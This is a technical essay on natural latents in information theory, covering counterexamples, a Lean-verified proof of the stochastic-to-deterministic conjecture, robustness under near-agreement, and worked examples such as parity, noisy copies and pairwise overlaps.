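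In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write that they found the flaw after about twenty hours of working through the proof, hoping to improve its bound. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error after resampling exceeded any fixed multiple of the original error.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose that in every million people, ten have a disease, and a medical test is positive for those ten and for one healthy person. Let X be whether a person is ill, Y the test result and Λ a copy of X. Then Λ mediates perfectly between X and Y, X determines it, and Y leaves only 4.8 millionths of a bit of uncertainty about it. Resampling Λ from Y labels each person who tests positive as ill with probability 10/11, including the healthy one.

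For someone who knows only that a person is healthy, the label "ill" is now possible but extremely unlikely, and a positive test makes it probable. The resulting error is 19 millionths of a bit, about four times the original. If the disease and the false positives are both a million times rarer, the ratio is nearly eight. Such surprises add to the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity, so the ratio has no upper limit. The example shows that the method of proof fails, but it does not refute the conjecture, because the copy of X was already a good deterministic latent.

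Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, tried to repair the step by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so rare outcomes cannot make it arbitrarily large. But the original conjecture uses KL divergence, which can be large even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small. In a note added to their announcement of the natural latents paper, Wentworth and Lorell reported that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was open again.

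Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples to the conjecture. For two bits, they numerically optimized deterministic and stochastic latents and compared the sums of their three errors. The best deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic sum. For pairs of three-valued observables, they found ratios near 1.79. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, although searches over larger tables can get stuck in one of many local optima.

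They also noted that the trivial latents put an upper limit on the total error of the best deterministic latent. A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), a copy of X has H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has H(Y|X), so the best deterministic latent has a total error no larger than the smallest of these. For the noisy copy, this limit is 0.469 bits, compared with a total error of 0.342 bits for Wyner's latent. They hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent has a total error much below the limit. A commenter pointed out that this cannot work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k fair bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but all three trivial latents have a total error of k bits.

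### The computer-checked proof

About a year after the original announcement, Lorell (2026) presented a new proof of the conjecture for two observables with finitely many values in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it with the help of large language models and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. He proved that some function of the observables has errors that sum to at most 1,771 times the corresponding sum for any stochastic latent. By late August 2026, contributors had reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported a proof that it cannot be lower than 1.948.

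Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but it cannot check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Several readers raised this concern, since language models sometimes add assumptions that make a task easier. One of them had written his own formal version of the conjecture before the announcement, without AI, and he derived it from Lorell's proof. That is strong evidence that the theorem is the intended one. But the proof gives little insight into why the theorem is true, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose.

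The conjecture therefore appears to be settled in this form, but the constant is too large for most uses. For the noisy copy, multiplying the error of 0.342 bits by 96 gives a limit of 33 bits, while a plain copy of X has an error of 0.469 bits. The guarantee improves on the trivial latents only if the stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of the trivial latents' error. Lorell expects the true constant to be between 2 and 5.

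A stronger theorem that a commenter wanted is false. It would require the deterministic latent to leave no more residual dependence than the stochastic one, and would let only its redundancy error grow. Another reader obtained a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5, using the noisy copy. Let the latent reveal X at random with probability 0.01 and be blank otherwise. It leaves 99% of the original dependence and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant leaves slightly too much dependence to qualify as a replacement. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits, about a hundred times as much, because a function of the data cannot reveal X only occasionally at random. Making the latent reveal X less often raises this ratio without limit. The counterexample does not affect the theorem about sums, which allows the constant's slightly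 larger mediation error.

The discussion also reports a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The proof covers latents that can be recovered from any single observable, latents that require all but one of the observables, and the cases in between.

### Agents who almost agree

All these results about Alice and Bob assume that they assign exactly the same distribution to the observables. This is a weakness, as Wentworth (2024) points out in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, because mixing a tiny amount of one distribution into another can completely change the natural latent.

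Let X and Y be strings of a million fair bits. Alice is almost certain that Y is a copy of X, and Bob is almost certain that the strings are independent, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. A copy of X is a natural latent under Alice's distribution to within about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is a natural latent under Bob's with about the same error. The copy contains a million bits and the constant contains none, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

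Alice and Bob are hardly near agreement, even though fifty bits is little compared with a million. Alice expects the strings to match, Bob expects them to differ, and one of them would almost certainly adopt the other's view after a single look at the data. A defender of natural latents could reply that people who disagree this much should not expect to share concepts.

A small change to the example weakens that reply. Suppose both agents think the strings are probably independent, but Alice gives copying a probability of 0.001 while Bob still gives it 2⁻⁵⁰. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.001, and the divergence is below 0.04 bits in both directions. Alice's natural latent records the whole string when X and Y match and is blank otherwise. Its entropy is about 1,000 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.011 bits. Bob's constant is still natural to within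 about a billionth of a bit under his own distribution, but it leaves about 1,000 bits of dependence unexplained under Alice's.

How serious this discrepancy is depends on how it is measured. Even by Alice's estimate, her latent is blank 99.9% of the time, and a constant represents it correctly in all those cases. The 1,000 bits are an average over many draws with nothing to record and a rare draw with a million bits. The discrepancy is acceptable if the two agents' concepts only need to match in most situations, but not if rare events with a lot of shared structure matter. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem still assumes exact agreement, but only about the observables the latent applies to, so Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else.

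## The same distributions under each constraint

When an exact natural latent exists, every constraint can select it. Without one, the constraints can select latents that differ in content as well as size. Four small distributions show the main patterns. The bits A, B, C, U, V and T are fair and independent.

- **Shared bit:** X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), the earlier case of two people who watch the same coin toss and each toss a private coin.
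- **Noisy copy:** X is a fair bit, and Y equals X except for a flip with probability 0.1.
- **Parity:** X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and X3 = X1 XOR X2.
- **Pairwise overlaps:** X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T) and X3 = (T, U).

The first three rows of the table give the smallest mediator by three measures, and the last two give the most detailed redundant latent. The figures here and below are calculated directly from the joint probabilities unless a source is named.

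| | Shared bit | Noisy copy | Parity | Pairwise overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest values | A (2 values) | Many latents, including copies of X and Y (2 values) | All the data (4 values) | U, V and T (8 values) |
| Least information | A (1 bit) | Wyner's latent (0.873 bits) | All the data (2 bits) | U, V and T (3 bits) |
| Least entropy | A (1 bit) | Lopsided latent (0.991 bits) | All the data (2 bits) | U, V and T (3 bits) |
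| Strong redundancy | A (1 bit) | Constant (0 bits) | Constant (0 bits) | Constant (0 bits) |
| Weak redundancy | A (1 bit) | Constant (0 bits) | All the data (2 bits) | U, V and T (3 bits) |

Only the shared bit gets the same answer in every row. In that case, A is an exact natural latent, so every mediator determines A, and a mediator with two values must be A itself.

The agreement depends on setting the cap at two. A cap of four also allows a copy of X, which contains 2 bits, one of them private.

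### Two measures of redundancy, two rankings

The noisy copy has no exact natural latent, so each candidate fails some condition. All figures except the number of values are in bits. Each error is given for X first, then for Y.

| Latent | Values | Residual dependence | Information | Entropy | Deterministic errors | Stochastic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
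| Copy of X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.469 | 0, 0.469 |
| Copy of both bits | 4 | 0 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0.469, 0.469 | 0.469, 0.469 |
| Wyner's latent | 2 | 0 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.298, 0.298 | 0.171, 0.171 |
| Lopsided latent | 2 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.991 | 0.252, 0.252 | 0.208, 0.208 |

The lopsided latent has the smaller deterministic error and Wyner's has the smaller stochastic error. Two identities explain the reversal. The sum rule from *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives the total stochastic error of any exact mediator as

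I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y).

For the deterministic total, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* starts from 2H(Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ). For an exact mediator the two subtracted terms add up to I(X,Y;Λ) + I(X;Y), so the deterministic total is

2H(Λ) − I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y).

Information about the data enters the two formulas with opposite signs, so among mediators with the same entropy, one that carries more information has a larger stochastic total and a smaller deterministic total. The copy of X, the lopsided latent and Wyner's latent all have entropies within 0.009 bits of 1 bit, so the two totals rank them in opposite orders. Their stochastic totals are 0.469, 0.417 and 0.342 bits, and their deterministic totals are 0.469, 0.503 and 0.596 bits.

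The ranking also depends on how the errors are combined. The copy of X has the smallest deterministic total, but its error for Y alone is larger than any single error of the other two. If the residual dependence counts toward a deterministic total, the constant's total is 0.531 bits, which is less than the total for Wyner's latent.

Only the deterministic measure includes randomness that neither bit reveals, and Wyner's latent contains more of it than the lopsided one. But guessing the latent from one bit gives the wrong answer 5.3% of the time with Wyner's latent and 5.6% with the lopsided one. The two are so close that which one looks more redundant depends on whether we use entropy or error rate.

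### Parity

Every mediator of the three parity bits determines all the data, by the earlier argument about latent classes. The smallest mediator is therefore a full copy of the data, with four values and 2 bits of entropy, even though the parity bits are pairwise independent.

Allowing some residual dependence does not reveal a more informative structure. Suppose ε bits of total correlation remain given the latent Λ. Since X1 and X2 determine the data, H(X|Λ) is at most H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ), so H(X3|Λ) ≤ ε by the definition of total correlation. By symmetry, each bit has at most ε bits of uncertainty left, so the latent must carry at least 2 − 2ε bits about the data. A latent that copies the full pattern with probability 1 − ε and is blank otherwise achieves this minimum. By comparison, a latent that always equals X1 carries 1 bit and leaves as much dependence as a constant latent.

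Parity has a short explanation. The rule X3 = X1 XOR X2 accounts for all the dependence, and a causal model with two independent inputs and one output can express it. But the rule is the same on every draw, so it is not a variable one can condition on, and an objective restricted to mediators can't return it.

The parity copy satisfies weak redundancy, because any two bits determine the third. This is an instance of a general result by Wentworth and Lorell. If every mediator determines a given latent, then that latent is a function of any n − 1 observables, because copying n − 1 observables always gives a mediator.

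Readers and authors have looked for a condition between weak and strong redundancy. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one reader objects that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. According to a reply, strong redundancy is indeed too strict here, but weak redundancy is too lenient, since a dog remains recognizable after losing far more than one atom. One possibility raised in the reply is to require that most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the latent, in the hope that such a latent approximately mediates. XOR constructions are counterexamples, but the reply suggests that a reasonable limit on the size of each observable might rule them out, because they need observables with enormous entropy.

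They do not need enormous observables. Let S and R be independent random numbers from 0 to 100, and define 100 observables by

Xi = S + iR, with the remainder taken on division by 101.

Any two observables are independent of each other, but together they determine S and R, as two points determine a line. Each observable has only 6.7 bits of entropy. Every sample of 2% of the observables determines S exactly, yet S explains none of the dependence, since the total correlation is about 653 bits without S and about 659 bits given S. Any repair would therefore need a very tight limit on size or some other condition.

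### Pairwise overlaps

In the last distribution, each pair of observables shares one bit, and no bit appears in all three. Liu and colleagues use this example with a private part added to each observable. X1 and X2 each determine V, so every mediator does too. By the same argument, every mediator also determines T and U, which the other two pairs share. The minimum information and the minimum entropy are therefore both three bits, and the minimum number of values is eight.

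The strongly redundant part is empty. Suppose a latent can be determined from each observable alone. If one of the three bits changes, one observable does not contain that bit and stays the same, so the latent must stay the same too. Changing one bit at a time leads from any pattern to any other, so the latent is constant.

Parity and pairwise overlaps look alike in the table, but adding private bits distinguishes them. If each overlapping observable also contains a private fair bit, the data have 6 bits of entropy and the smallest mediator still has only 3. Minimizing information then discards half the data and keeps exactly what some pair shares. If the parity variables also contain private bits, the smallest mediator is again less than a full copy, but its 2 bits include information that no pair shares.

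Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, assigns each latent to the set of observables it helps determine, rather than requiring a single latent to account for all the overlaps. As *Elementary Condensation* explains, three observables have seven such sets, and the latents whose sets include a given observable must together be enough to rebuild it. Here V belongs to {X1, X2}, T to {X2, X3} and U to {X1, X3}, and the other four sets have no latents.

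*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes how to score such an arrangement. For each group of observables, one adds up the entropies of the latents that contribute to it, each conditional on the latents above it, and compares the sum with the group's joint entropy. For X1 alone, U and V contribute 2 bits, which is the entropy of X1. A single latent containing all three bits would contribute 3 bits. With separate latents, the sum equals the joint entropy for every group, so the arrangement is a perfect condensation. Pooling the latents that contribute to more than one observable recovers (U, V, T). The post proves that any latent pooled this way satisfies mediation and weak redundancy, or satisfies them approximately if the condensation is approximate.

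Parity has no perfect condensation. The post reports that in a perfect condensation, each latent must be a function of any single observable to which it contributes. Since every pair of parity bits is independent, a latent that contributes to two of them must be constant. That leaves one latent for each bit, and these latents would have to be jointly independent, but the bits are not. Condensation therefore separates two cases that weak redundancy treats alike. However, it doesn't provide a single summary variable, and noisy data are as much of a problem for it as for redundancy. The noisy copy has no perfect condensation either, because any latent that can be read exactly from either bit alone is constant.

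The distributions also differ in the gap between the entropy of the largest redundant latent and that of the smallest mediator. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* locates the trade-off between the two conditions in this gap. With strong redundancy, the gap is 0 bits for the shared bit, 0.991 for the noisy copy, 2 for parity and 3 for the overlaps. The overlaps have the widest gap, although every shared bit in them can be read without error from two observables. A wide gap can therefore come from local structure as well as from noisy or obscure structure.

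### Adding observables

With only X1 and X2 from the overlaps, V is an exact natural latent, so Wyner's C and the common part K are both 1 bit. Adding X3 raises C to 3 bits and lowers K to 0 bits.

Adding an observable can never lower C or raise K. A mediator for a larger set of observables is also a mediator for any subset, and it carries no more information about the subset than about the whole. The best mediator for the larger set therefore gives an upper bound on C for the subset. This proof is by Liu and colleagues, and it also works for common entropy and nonnegative rank. For K, a latent that can be recovered from every observable in the larger set can also be recovered from every observable in the subset, so adding an observable can only remove candidates.

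A larger C does not always mean that the observables have less in common. In another example from Liu and colleagues, each observable is a separate noisy reading of one fair bit, and C approaches the entropy of that bit as readings accumulate. With an error rate of 0.053, two readings form the noisy copy, and the hidden bit is Wyner's latent. Its stochastic redundancy errors, in bits, are:

| Readings | C | Error when one reading is missing | Error when only one reading is available |
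|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.873 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.080 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.026 | 0.278 |

As the number of readings grows, the hidden bit approaches perfect weak redundancy, but its strong redundancy error rises toward 0.298 bits. K stays at zero throughout. In the exact case, too, adding an observable cannot shrink the weakly redundant part. If any n − 1 of the n original observables reveal a latent, then any n of the new n + 1 include at least n − 1 of the originals, so they still reveal it.

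### Regrouping the same data

Merging observables has the reverse effect. If the separate observables are independent given Λ, so are any groups of them, and if each observable reveals Λ, so does each group. Merging therefore never raises C or lowers K. Treating the parity bits as two observables, (X1, X2) and X3, makes X3 an exact natural latent. C falls from 2 bits to 1 and K rises from 0 to 1, although the joint distribution of the three bits is unchanged.

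Six buckets in a row hold three messages, each a fair bit. Message U is in buckets 1 and 2, V is in buckets 3 and 4, and T is in buckets 5 and 6. The entropy of the most detailed weakly redundant latent, given in the last column, depends heavily on how the buckets are grouped.

| Observables | C (bits) | Strong redundancy, K (bits) | Weak redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate buckets | 3 | 0 | 3 |
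| 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Odd buckets, even buckets | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, each message lies inside one group, so the groups are independent and there is nothing to explain. The third row reproduces the pairwise overlaps. In the fourth, both groups contain every message, so the full list of messages is an exact natural latent.

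An example of this kind first circulated informally, with the claim that the list of messages is a natural latent of the separate buckets but stops being one when neighbors merge. Its author later added a correction saying that the list does not satisfy the required stability condition. The correction is right under strong redundancy, because bucket 1 reveals only U. The list passes the weak test for separate buckets, because each message can still be recovered after any one bucket is lost. After partners merge, it fails the weak test too, because losing a group then means losing a message.

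Wentworth and Lorell note that any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, so the bias is almost weakly redundant over the individual rolls. But their error bound grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables instead.

The difference is easy to calculate for a coin, which is a two-sided die. Suppose every bias is equally likely, and let the latent be whether most of 1,001 flips are heads. Any 1,000 of the flips leave the majority undecided only if exactly 500 of them are heads, which has probability 1/1,001. The error for each single flip is therefore 1/1,001 of a bit. The guarantee adds up the errors for all 1,001 flips, which gives exactly 1 bit. This equals the entropy of the latent, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If the flips are split into batches of 500 and 501, each batch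 leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the majority, for a total of about 0.08 bits. The true uncertainty given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

Larger groups do not remove every error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* illustrates its half-bit remainder with a biased die, but its calculation is for two outcomes, with one unknown probability. A six-sided die has five free probabilities. A second batch of rolls halves the variance of the estimate in each of the five dimensions, which adds about 2.5 bits of information about the bias. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, 500 rolls carry about 15 bits about the bias, so the information available only from the second batch is about a sixth of that amount.

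Groups can also be too small. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two single flips of a coin have no good natural latent, because they contain too little data to identify the bias. The two flips have 0.082 bits of mutual information, and the bias has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.197 bits for each flip.

The same authors warn against replacing the bias with the observed frequencies. Anyone who knows the exact number of heads and all but one of the flips can work out the last flip. For 1,000 flips, using the frequencies raises the weak redundancy error for each flip from 0.0007 bits to 0.72 and leaves about 4.9 bits of dependence among the flips, where the bias leaves none. The observed proportion differs from the bias by only a percentage point or so, but the exact count contains information about every flip.

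### What each constraint presupposes

Karakasis and Saad distinguish two reasons for combining several recordings. In some applications, each recording is incomplete, and the goal is a fuller description of the whole. In others, each recording already contains the signal, and the goal is to discard everything else. A mediator for the overlaps serves the first goal, because it collects all three bits, and redundancy serves the second. Both answers are valid, so the choice between them depends on the goal.

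A cap on the number of values the latent can take assumes that the number of kinds is known or can be justified, and that a rare kind counts as much as a common one. It suits classification into a few groups, such as genotypes or diagnoses, when there are enough observables to rule out latents that just copy one of them. Two groups usually require at least three binary observables.

Minimizing information assumes that randomness unrelated to the data should not be penalized and that the penalty should be averaged over many draws. These assumptions fit Wyner's two coding problems, but they need a separate justification when the latent is a hidden cause, because a hidden cause need not be the least informative mediator.

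Limiting entropy works well for simulating single draws exactly and for testing a proposed cause whose entropy has a known upper limit. It works less well as a general preference for simple causes, because the choice can depend on a tiny difference, as it does for the noisy copy.

The strict common part suits parties who must compute the same value without communicating. Liu and colleagues mention generating cryptographic keys, where keys that nearly match are useless. The strict common part requires that some combinations of values never occur, so noisy data usually need one of the relaxed versions.

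Natural latents suit agents who want their concepts to be translatable without knowing which mediator another agent uses. The agents must agree on both the probabilities and how to divide the world into observables. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind parts separated in space or time, but their theorem works for any division, including each of the bucket groupings. They also expect many systems to arrive at natural latents on their own, because a predictor with limited bandwidth should favor the smallest mediator, and one that must withstand the loss of individual inputs should favor the largest redundant latent. In the noisy copy, however, limited bandwidth favors a latent with 0.873 bits of information, while the need to withstand lost inputs, taken strictly, favors a constant.
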